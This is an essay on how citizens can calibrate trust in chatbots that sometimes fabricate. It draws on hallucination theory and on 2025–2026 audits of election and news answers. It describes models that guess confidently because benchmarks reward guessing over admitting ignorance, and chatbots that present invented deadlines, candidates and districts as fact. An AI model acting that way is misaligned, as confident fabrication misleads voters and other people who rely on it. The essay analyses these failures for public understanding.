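# Trust calibration when citizens rely on AI systems that sometimes fabricate information

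## Trust, reliance and fabricated answers

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how often that system is right. The idea comes from research on pilots, plant operators and other people who work with automatic equipment, and for decades it mostly concerned trained staff and machines built for one job. Chatbots have given it a much wider use. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text. People now ask them about voting rules, welfare benefits, court rulings and candidates for office. Most of the answers are good, but some are false, and the false ones tend to read exactly like the good ones. Citizens therefore have to decide how far to trust a chatbot without knowing which of its answers are false.

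### A wrong deadline

In October 2026 the Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, was testing seven chatbots with real voters' questions. Anthropic's Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting on the study. Anthropic replied that part of the research used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with answers from the ordinary website and found them similar.

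A voter who has moved house asks a chatbot when she must register, and it confidently gives her a fabricated date. Her *trust* is an attitude, the expectation that she can depend on the chatbot's answers. Her *reliance* is what she does, which here means putting the date in her calendar and looking no further. Trust and reliance can easily diverge. Someone who thinks poorly of chatbots may still act on an answer late at night because the clerk's office is closed, and someone who trusts them a good deal may phone the clerk anyway because a missed deadline can't be undone. Phoning the clerk is *verification*, checking an answer against another source. Verification can also miss the error, for instance if she checks against a page left over from the last election.

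An *error* is any incorrect answer. A *fabrication*, which most people call a hallucination, is a narrower kind of error in which a model makes up false content and presents it as fact. If no document ever gave that Michigan date, the model fabricated it. If the date was right for some earlier election, the answer is outdated, which is an error with a different cause and remedy. A reader can't tell which it was from the answer alone. In 2024, PBS reported, four of five chatbots in a test wrongly told Nevada voters that registration would close weeks before Election Day. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, so the answers may have been based on the old law or made up. The harm was also the opposite of Michigan's, since a Nevadan who believed the chatbot might have stayed home when there was still time to register.

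An AI system can also mislead people by leaving information out, even if everything it states is correct. In 2026 retests that CyberScoop described, two models made no errors on election questions in three states, but ChatGPT usually left out some candidates when testers asked who was running in a primary for governor.

Much of people's experience in judging human sources does not help them judge AI fabrications. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, distinguishes these from human misinformation on the grounds that no belief or motive lies behind them. Asking what a source stands to gain can help a voter spot a false date from a campaign worker, but not one invented by a chatbot.

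She can reasonably ask about a system's *reliability*, which is how often its answers are correct for a stated kind of question over a stated period. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 registration questions correctly. A voter who expects about one answer in ten to be wrong has *calibrated trust*, meaning that her trust matches the system's reliability. That does little for her in Michigan, where she needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones case by case. Her trust can be calibrated even if she has no discrimination. If she then rejects ten answers at random, she will on average reject nine correct ones and one incorrect one. She will handle 82 of the 100 properly, compared with 90 if she had accepted them all. Accepting an incorrect answer is *overreliance*, and rejecting a correct one is *underreliance*. Rejecting answers at random reduces her overreliance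 from ten cases to nine but raises her underreliance from none to nine.

The arithmetic affects what any notice to users could achieve. A *general warning*, such as the line under the text box saying that the system can make mistakes, doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so it can do little more than shift users' overall level of trust. An *answer-level signal*, such as a confidence label, a hedge or a source link attached to one answer, could in principle help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, provided that the signal correlates with accuracy.

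### Why language models fabricate

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit a model to a huge body of text until the probabilities it assigns to sentences resemble those found in human writing. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews praised it. The sentence is an excellent prediction of what people write, but if a model generates it at random, it is almost certainly false. A model can therefore get better at predicting text without getting better at giving voters true information.

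Some facts follow from rules. For example, anyone who has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that pair before. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to fabricate such systematic facts. Other facts are arbitrary, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from the rest of the data. Registration deadlines are mostly arbitrary too, because knowing Ohio's date doesn't let you work out Michigan's.

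Predictions of how often a model will get arbitrary facts wrong can be based on an old statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate. If a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, 200 of them of species she has seen only once, the estimate puts the chance that her next sighting is of a new species at about 20%. Similarly, the share of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training text (Kalai and Vempala call them monofacts) estimates the share that the text missed altogether.

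Then comes the step that produces falsehoods. If a fifth of the arbitrary facts in future text will be new, a model that predicts well must put about a fifth of its probability on statements it never met in training. Among those statements it has no way to separate true from false, and the false ones outnumber the true ones enormously. So nearly all of that fifth lands on falsehoods. In the simplest version of the theorem, with at least 99% probability over training sets,

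$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} \;-\; \text{miscalibration} \;-\; \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible fabrications}|} \;-\; \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. Miscalibration has a technical sense here, concerning the model and having nothing to do with anyone's trust: a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance. The uncomfortable result is that a model with honest probabilities, trained on text without a single error in it, still fabricates.

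Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem doesn't make fabrication inevitable, since developers can lower the rate after pretraining, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated. The theorem also doesn't explain invented references, a well-known failure of early chatbots. Titles of books and articles mostly appear many times in the training data, so these inventions must have some other cause, perhaps limited capacity. Their most relevant point for civic questions is that facts seen only once can come from sources such as the notes of public meetings, which are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats elsewhere. A township's change of polling place, for example, may appear on only one page, while the date of a presidential election appears on a great many.

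Simulations support this account. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied how much of a training set was novel, fabrication changed as the theory predicts. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) describes an experiment that used the other term in the formula. Fabrication fell when a model was deliberately made overconfident in facts it had learned well.

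Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later generalized the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. To generate valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell whether each candidate statement is valid. They imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one from the other. They prove that the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate on this test. When there is no pattern to learn, the model can't sort the statements reliably, so it must also generate errors. Birthdays are an example, since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

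A model could avoid fabricating answers by saying "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned the answer. Developers often try to reduce fabrication during post-training, the refinement stage that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing a date with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Even with a one-in-fifty chance, guessing scores better on average. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty and never fabricates. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want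 the scoring changed on the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, because adding a few tests for fabrication would leave the incentive to guess in place on all the others.

Their own example resembles the Michigan answer. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Such guesses are specific and usually carry no warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge.

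*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two explanations besides the statistical one. The first is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be right on all possible inputs. The second is research tracing some falsehoods to post-training, because the human raters whose judgements steer it prefer answers that agree with them. The proof would hold even for a system that failed on one input in a billion, which a voter could live with. She needs to know how often a chatbot gets her kind of question wrong, and neither the proof nor the once-seen-facts theorem gives that rate for a finished chatbot that has gone through post-training and can search the web.

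### What web search repairs

Looking facts up is the obvious remedy when a model cannot recall them reliably, and theory supports it. Kalai and Vempala note that consulting a database of facts makes sense even if it contains only the training data. A model may be unable to recall a fact that appeared only once in training, but one copy is enough for a search to find. Search also reaches pages published after training ended, so a model can easily look up a deadline that a county posted last month, even though it could not have learned the date in training.

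It does not ensure that the page is reliable, though. In February 2025, Shao recalls, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented as fact a human-written April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. An outdated page from the previous election can mislead people in the same way. Campaigns and influence operations also now produce content for chatbots to repeat. Bot Mutiny reports that in the nonprofit's study, chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources when questions were built on opponents' attacks on a candidate.

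A model can also fabricate information when it turns a retrieved page into an answer. Earlier research that Kalai and Vempala review found that models added facts to summaries that were absent from the source document, even when told to use only that document. A checker could remove these additions by comparing the summary with the document, so they are not statistically inevitable, and OpenAI has reported larger reductions in this kind of fabrication than in open-ended fabrication. When a search finds nothing useful, the incentive to guess returns, and Kalai and colleagues present their analysis as applying to search-and-retrieval systems too. A voter with a link to the official page can at least check the answer easily, though she may not do so.

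### Misuse and disuse

All of this makes reliability vary from one question to the next, which makes it hard to know how much to trust an answer. The standard account of calibrated trust comes from John D. Lee and Katrina A. See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of why people so often rely on automatic systems badly. *Trust in Automation* treats trust as a person's attitude towards something she expects to help her reach a goal, when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. It argues that trust matters most when a system is too complex for its user to understand fully, as chatbots are for almost everyone who uses them.

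People can trust a system more or less than its abilities warrant. Too much trust leads to *misuse*, where people rely on the system when it fails, as the voter does when she copies the Michigan date into her calendar. Too little leads to *disuse*, where people turn down help that would have served them, such as a man who gets the correct deadline from a chatbot but goes by a neighbour's memory instead. Disuse is harder to see because nobody files a complaint about a correct answer they ignored, so a count of chatbot failures will always make over-trust look like the only problem.

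Lee and See also consider how precisely trust matches capability. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes when capability changes, and good *specificity* if it applies to particular functions and times instead of to the system as a whole. Both are hard to achieve with chatbots. One chatbot may be nearly perfect on the date of a general election but poor on a township clerk's opening hours, so a single level of trust in "ChatGPT" will be too low for the first question and too high for the second. Reliability also changes over time as developers update the models.

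People form trust partly from a system's past performance. A plant operator can usually soon see on the gauges whether the controller did its job, but a voter who was given a wrong date finds out when she tries to register, perhaps weeks later. If the false answer was about a candidate's record, she may never find out. Practice alone therefore can't be counted on to calibrate her trust.

### What citizens ask

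In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used two language models to label users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, dating from 2023 to 2025. Politics appeared in 3.9% of conversations, under a broad definition that includes drafting a complaint to an agency or asking how a benefit works. Most political messages were practical. Of nearly 249,000, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% involved drafting text and 11.8% involved processing documents. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%.

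When someone pastes in an official letter and asks for a summary, they can check the summary for fabrications against the letter. When they ask an open question, the facts have to come from the model's memory or a search, and open questions are by far the larger group. In WildChat, the largest collection, elections and voting accounted for 4.8% of political conversations, or roughly one in 600 of all conversations, while policy and government services accounted for 18.7% each. A wrong answer about a benefit is a more typical civic risk than a wrong voting deadline, even if the wrong deadline would attract more news coverage.

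None of the three collections is a random sample of users or of voters. WildChat's users agreed to let researchers release their conversations, a second group was trying out a site for comparing models, and the third had chosen to make their chats public. Politics took up 18.7% of the shared chats and under 4% of the other two collections, which shows how much the results depend on how the chats were collected. The labels also err towards inclusion. In a benchmark of 3,000 messages, human coders rejected about 23% of the main model's political labels. Because Zu coded only what users wrote, his study does not measure whether they got good answers. The political share was 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3% in North America, and it was higher where governments restrict the internet. This pattern deserves follow-up. It may simply reflect different kinds of people using the service in those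 places, but if chatbots are replacing scarce or censored information there, their users will have fewer other sources to check an answer against.

Surveys give larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations, so someone who asks one political question among a hundred others still counts. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published by the polling centre AP-NORC, reports that 21% of 2,140 US adults polled in late September 2026 had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue. The share was 12% for learning how to vote, 10% for how to register and 10% for deciding whom to vote for. A few weeks later, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, put the share who do so at 8%. Much of the gap probably comes from wording, because AP-NORC included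 intentions and Pew asked what people were doing. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll in which 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes what those users wanted. Forty percent wanted details of registration, polling places or postal voting. That is about 3% of all adults, a small share but still millions of people, though the estimate rests on 427 respondents and has a margin of error of 5.7 points. Seventy-six percent sought candidates' positions, and 71% were checking things they had heard or read elsewhere. That last use makes the chatbot part of *democratic deliberation*, citizens' exchange of reasons and facts about public decisions, whether in a formal assembly or over dinner.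 An error there spreads when, for example, a woman is wrongly told that her cousin's claim is false and goes back to correct him.

Chatbot use is growing from a modest base. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), a Pew report, found that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, but 65% never did and only 1% preferred to get news that way. Far more people see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches for a deadline and acts on the AI summary is relying on a language model, perhaps only because she trusts the search engine.

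## How often AI systems answer civic questions wrongly

Whether it makes sense to rely on such a summary, or on a chatbot, depends on how often it is right. Several organizations tried to measure this before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Reported error rates range from 0% to 48%, and one audit that defined flaws more broadly found them in 90% of election answers. Most of the variation comes from differences in what the auditors asked and what they counted as a mistake.

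### Registering and voting

The zero error rate comes from *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, a US nonprofit. It tested two products that voters are especially likely to encounter: the free version of ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search. In September and October 2025, researchers collected 497 answers from six states on how to register and when the primary and general elections were. They checked the answers against official state websites and counted an answer as inaccurate if any verifiable claim in it was wrong. They found that 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's were inaccurate. In January and February 2026, they collected another 402 answers and found no inaccurate ones.

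The improvement is probably real, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The later one covered three states and a wider set of questions. Around 2 February, partway through that round, Google also began answering many election questions with a list of links and only nine words of text, which left little room for factual errors. All 79 answers that the researchers obtained through an account with a history of election-sceptical browsing took this form, so they can't show whether such a history changes what a voter reads. Google's change doesn't affect ChatGPT's result of zero errors. Still, even 402 answers without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, and ChatGPT supplied only some of the 402, so its upper limit is higher.

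When the researchers asked Google's AI why the format had changed, its response was that links would improve accuracy and reduce hallucinations, and that the change would help make AI search more profitable. States United treats the remark about profit as an admission, but it is weak evidence of Google's motives because the AI may have fabricated it.

States United also considers whether an answer directs voters to their state's election website, where they can register or confirm a date. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers, and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6%. The exception was the question about the nearest polling place, for which ChatGPT mentioned the site 88.2% of the time. A chatbot that doesn't have a voter's address can do little more than refer them to the official lookup tool.

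The study for Innovating for the Public Good, which uncovered the wrong Michigan deadlines, had worse results. NPR reported in November 2026 that 13.9% of the answers the seven chatbots gave in October about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four would have averaged about 7%. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

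The most detailed audit is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, published in September by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism. In June 2026, they asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, which the team discussed with current and former election officials. The other five each contained a false or misleading claim, such as that drop boxes are a known route for fraud.

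For each ordinary question, the researchers first wrote a full answer from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. A language model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts made the final judgement. In English, 71% of answers were accurate, current and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% of its answers accurate, current and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and xAI scored between 61% and 66%.

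In Spanish, the overall figure dropped to 55%, and every model did worse. About two-thirds of the decline came from answers that were mostly right but omitted a deadline or an exception. The rest came from a more serious problem, outdated or inaccurate answers, which rose from 12% to 18% of the total. Even the simple question of whether one can vote by mail got a complete answer only 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points below English. Literal translation made the answers worse by confusing terms with distinct meanings in election law, such as "polling place" and "county election office."

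Many of the worst results involved rules that had changed recently. In Arizona's 2026 elections, a voter whose signature doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after Election Day to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days, so a voter who checked one chatbot against another would usually have found that both gave the wrong deadline. All six models answered in at least one language that Pennsylvania election officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

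Shared mistakes like these suggest that up-to-date pages were hard to find. In Ohio, however, the best model gave fully satisfactory answers 83% of the time and the worst only 30%, which suggests that the models differed in their ability to work through layered rules.

The models handled false claims much better. They refuted the misleading premise in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and very rarely endorsed it. However, a language model did this part of the coding, and staff reviewed only a 5% sample. Most of the claims were also old and famous, and journalists had already debunked them at length. On a vaguer question about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, only xAI's Grok refuted the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore describe their results as a best case, which may not hold for a new rumour about one county.

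### Candidates and districts

States United also found that 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete. These omissions did not count as errors, so the error rate remained 0%. Most of the gaps were in Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and others were still filing. For these questions, ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and rarely linked to the state's filing records, which would have confirmed who was running.

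For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. In 48% of cases, the chatbot did not say which congressional district the address was in. When it did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district.

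Other outlets reported the larger number as an error rate. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) credits the *Post* and gives both figures in the text, but the line under the headline says "a nearly 48-percent error rate." A reader who stops there will think that chatbots get about half of all election questions wrong, which the *Post* did not find.

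A voter guide that names the wrong district does much more harm than one that names none, though leaving it out is still a failing because the voter can't tell which House candidates are hers. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often because they usually named no district, while Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong for more than one address in five. A chatbot that names no district and sends the voter to an official lookup tool is doing what States United recommends for polling places. If auditors penalize that as much as a wrong district, they recreate the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize in benchmarks.

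Some of the guides contained false statements. ChatGPT listed a US Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. For an address in Maryland, Google's AI Mode gave the wrong district and listed Steny Hoyer as a candidate, though the congressman had announced his retirement in January. Claude wrote that it could "confirm" a Senate contest in Wyoming between two people who were in fact running for state treasurer and superintendent of schools.

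At least one of these errors came from a source the chatbot used. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it had used a website with largely AI-generated content. The site's owner, who described himself to the *Post* as "just a guy with a laptop," corrected the page.

Amazon said it had identified the cause of the errors, and it stopped Alexa from making voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems check claims against trusted data. OpenAI said it fixes problems when it hears of them and shows users its sources. Both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan supplier of voting information. Schaul and Duncan observe that these partnerships had not prevented significant errors.

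British tests found similar problems. On 27 March 2026, ahead of the Scottish Parliament election, the think tank Demos put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each of five services. *A Scottish Post* (Robinson, 2026) reports that 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. Grok had the lowest error rate at 9.0%, followed by Gemini at 21.8%, while ChatGPT reached 46.2% and the companion chatbot Replika 56.4%. With so few questions per service, ChatGPT's rate could be about eleven points higher or lower, but its gap from Grok is too wide to be due to chance. Local Government Lawyer lists errors including the wrong election date and wrong advice about identification. One service fabricated a candidate, and another answer included a fabricated expenses scandal that could damage a real person's reputation.

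Robinson also reports that BBC Wales found similar problems when it tested six chatbots with fictional voters shortly before the Welsh election in May. Gemini suggested a member of the Welsh parliament who had died in 2025. For the same undecided voter, ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, and Grok suggested Reform.

### News and political advice

When an AI system suggests a party to a voter, it is hard to say whether the suggestion is wrong unless the right answer is fixed in advance. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) did this for Hungary's 2026 election by giving ChatGPT and Gemini sets of beliefs that matched the positions of particular parties, using material from the Hungarian voting-advice service Voksmonitor. Both systems had trouble connecting some of these voters with the party that shared their views. A wrong answer here means disagreement with Voksmonitor's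 matching, which is a reasonable standard but less definite than a date in a statute.

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a project coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union and led by the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, and 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, including fabricated details and outdated facts.

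Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports much worse results from a later American audit by Forum AI, whose chief executive used to run news partnerships at Meta. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and foreign affairs to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

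*Voters are using AI to fact-check*, published in anchorchange, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's own experts, reported the finding under a headline that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time." Its first paragraph explains that an answer could also fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing an outlet that a foreign state controls, so the 90% could include answers with no factual errors. For a voter deciding whether to believe a statement, the relevant figure is 36%, which is still high.

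Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request for the data is fair because judging bias takes more interpretation than checking a date, and outsiders can't tell how strict the experts were without seeing the answers.

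AI companies and publishers say their licensing deals will make news answers more accurate. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) finds no published support for this claim as of May 2026. It cites a test in which ChatGPT's search function failed completely 57% of the time, even though the test included articles from publishers with such deals.

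### Why the audits disagree

The error rate for ISD's 900 English answers depends heavily on the definition of an error. It is 6% if only inaccurate answers count, 12% if outdated answers are added, and 29% if incomplete ones are also included (the percentages for each category don't quite add up to the total because of rounding).

Omissions should arguably count too. ISD's coding rules reserve the label "incomplete" for answers that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polls. Yet its summary treats only the 12% of answers that were outdated or inaccurate as potentially misleading voters seriously. Under ISD's own rules, some of the remaining 16% could equally lead to a lost vote. However, almost any short answer is incomplete if there are enough exceptions to list, so this category depends more on the analysts' judgement.

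Different definitions of an error explain only part of the gap, however. An outdated deadline contradicts the official website, so States United would have called it an error too. By that standard, the answers ISD collected would still have had an error rate of roughly 12%, while States United found no errors in its own test. The questions probably explain much of the difference. States United asked questions such as when the general election takes place, while ISD asked what happens to a ballot with a mismatched signature. ISD also chose its states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and it warns against reading its figures as a national estimate.

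Small changes in a question can also affect the answer. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without them still counts if the signature matches. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained that a matching signature was enough. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 did. The models could provide this information, but a voter who didn't already know to ask about the rule was unlikely to get it.

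Web access also makes a difference. ISD switched search on for every model, but some answers cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched. Only a third of the answers without sources were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. But citing more sources didn't help much. Gemini cited about three times as many as GPT-5.5 and was slightly less accurate.

Anthropic objected that the seven-chatbot study partly used a developer interface, the channel through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The same objection applies to other audits. ISD used developer interfaces for five of its six models, and it acknowledges that these may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Claude's own app, for example, has a banner that directs users to a voting-information service, which a test that collects only the generated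 answer will miss.

The objection has limits. The nonprofit behind the seven-chatbot study compared the two routes and got similar results. A banner gives the voter a way to discover an error but does not make the answer more accurate. In its version of *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News also defended an earlier test that had used developer interfaces, pointing out that many people use these models through other companies' apps. The tests seem to measure the models reasonably well and the finished products less well.

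That earlier test also shows how quickly the figures become outdated. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), expert raters judged 40% of the answers harmful and 39% incomplete. The best model, GPT-4, was inaccurate one time in five. The test was small and used different questions, so comparing its figures with later ones can't measure how much accuracy has changed. But the States United and ISD results for OpenAI's newer models make it very likely that answers to routine voting questions have improved since then.

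Companies also change their products between elections and sometimes in the middle of a study, as Google did in February. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after the *Post* contacted them, so part of that audit was out of date almost as soon as it was published. The law can also change, so an answer that ISD marked correct in June could be wrong by November if a court ruled in between.

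Even a single day's result depends partly on chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. ISD asked each question once per model and language and treats the differences between models as indicative. The gap between 89% and 61% is too large to attribute to chance, but the order of the four models between 61% and 66% means very little. Meta's position is especially uncertain because the researchers had to question its chatbot by hand.

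None of these audits gives a rate for fabrication alone. ISD comes closest, finding 6% of answers inaccurate, but that category includes both invented requirements and ordinary misstatements.

### One chatbot, several error rates

The results for ChatGPT alone cover nearly the whole range.

| Audit | Date | Subject | Result for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | October 2025 | Registration and election dates, six US states | 8.2% of answers contained an error |
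| States United | January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates, three US states | 0% contained an error; 88.9% of lists of candidates for governor were incomplete |
| Demos, as told by Robinson | March 2026 | Elections in three Scottish constituencies | 46.2% contained an error |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules, ten US states | 11% in English and 18% in Spanish were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate |
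| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Voting logistics | About 10% were wrong or outdated |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026 | Voter guides for US addresses | Usually named no congressional district |

People could not judge how much to trust ChatGPT from any one of these rows. An average would be worse, because it wouldn't describe any question that people ask. Headline error rates for "AI" have the same problem on a larger scale. A voter who has read about the 48% figure may ignore a correct election date, while one who has heard that errors fell to zero may mistake an incomplete list of four candidates for the full ballot.

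The audits support fairly high trust when a voter asks a leading chatbot, in English, for the date of a general election. They support much less trust when she asks in Spanish, or when the answer depends on a recently changed rule, her circumstances, or her exact address. She can notice these conditions before she reads the answer, so they can help her judge how much to trust it even if she can't tell from the answer itself whether it is true.

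Nearly all of these audits concern elections or the news, although Zu found far more conversations about government services than about elections. De la Fuente and colleagues expect that chatbots may do worse on less visible civic matters, because officials and journalists publish less about them. If they are right, chatbots are more likely to give a wrong answer about a housing benefit than about Election Day, and people asking about the benefit have no published error rate to consult.

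## How much trust a given error rate warrants

Someone who knows an AI system's published error rate must still decide whether to act on an answer at once or spend a few minutes checking it. The wiser choice depends on how much she could lose if the answer is wrong, as well as on how often the system makes mistakes.

### When a check is worth the time

Let *h* be the chance that an answer contains a harmful error, *L* the loss from acting on that error, *c* the cost of checking, and *d* the chance that a check catches the error. If she acts without checking, her expected loss is *h* × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* for certain, and she still loses *L* whenever there is an error that the check misses. Checking is the better choice when

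$$c + h(1-d)L < hL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad h \times d \times L > c.$$

Suppose that *h* is 5.9%, the share of voting answers in the seven-chatbot study that could mislead a voter, and that looking up the county's website takes five minutes and catches nine errors in ten. A voter should then check if acting on a wrong answer would be worse for her than losing about 94 minutes, which is 5 / (0.059 × 0.9). If she would queue for two hours to vote, she should check a registration deadline, because missing it could stop her from voting. She needn't check when the polls open if the worst that can happen is a twenty-minute wait outside.

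If *h* fell to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to about 18.5 hours. Few everyday questions have that much at stake, but some do. A tenant who misses the deadline to appeal against a refused housing benefit, for example, could lose weeks of income. Better systems would therefore leave fewer questions worth checking, though some would remain. A person who follows the rule would also make fewer mistakes, but the worst of them could be more serious. At 5.9%, she checks any answer that could lose her more than 94 minutes if it were wrong, while at 0.5% she accepts a small risk of losing up to 18.5 hours.

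Gans, an economist who helped design a chatbot for university courses, argues that the best rate of fabrication isn't zero. Developers can always reduce errors by making a system refuse more questions, but a system that refuses too many is useless. He recommends other tools when the stakes are high, and notes the worry that people pay less attention as a system gets more reliable. Under the checking rule, some decline in attention is sensible, but it is a mistake to stop checking high-stakes answers too.

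The rule needs a value for *h*, but Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, doubts that any single percentage will do, for much the same reasons that the audits disagreed. A rough value is often enough, though. If the true rate is half of 5.9%, the threshold rises to about 188 minutes, and if it is double, the threshold falls to about 47 minutes. A registration deadline is probably worth checking in either case.

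The formula makes two other simplifications that matter more. It treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a small but certain loss with the same average, so a voter who would hate to lose her vote should check at a lower error rate than the formula suggests. It also assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss, which isn't true if she discovers the real deadline the day after it passed.

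The most doubtful assumption is that checks never lead anyone to discard a correct answer. Suppose a check wrongly overturns 2% of correct answers, and each such mistake does as much harm as acting on an incorrect answer. With *h* at 5.9%, the threshold then rises from 94 to about 146 minutes. With *h* at 0.5%, the check does more harm than good however much is at stake, because it overturns more correct answers than incorrect ones. It therefore makes no sense to check a very reliable system against something as fallible as a neighbour's memory.

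Asking a second chatbot is quicker than finding the official page but catches fewer errors. When five models gave an outdated Arizona signature deadline, a voter who had asked one of them and then tried another model at random would have seen a different answer only one time in five. If asking again takes a minute and *d* is 0.2, the threshold is about 85 minutes, close to that for the official website. But if two chatbots disagreed, she wouldn't know from that alone which one was right. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots leaves a person little better off than consulting one.

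### Calibrated on average

The rule's advice is the same for every answer with the same *h* and stakes, so much depends on whether a person can tell more doubtful answers from less doubtful ones.

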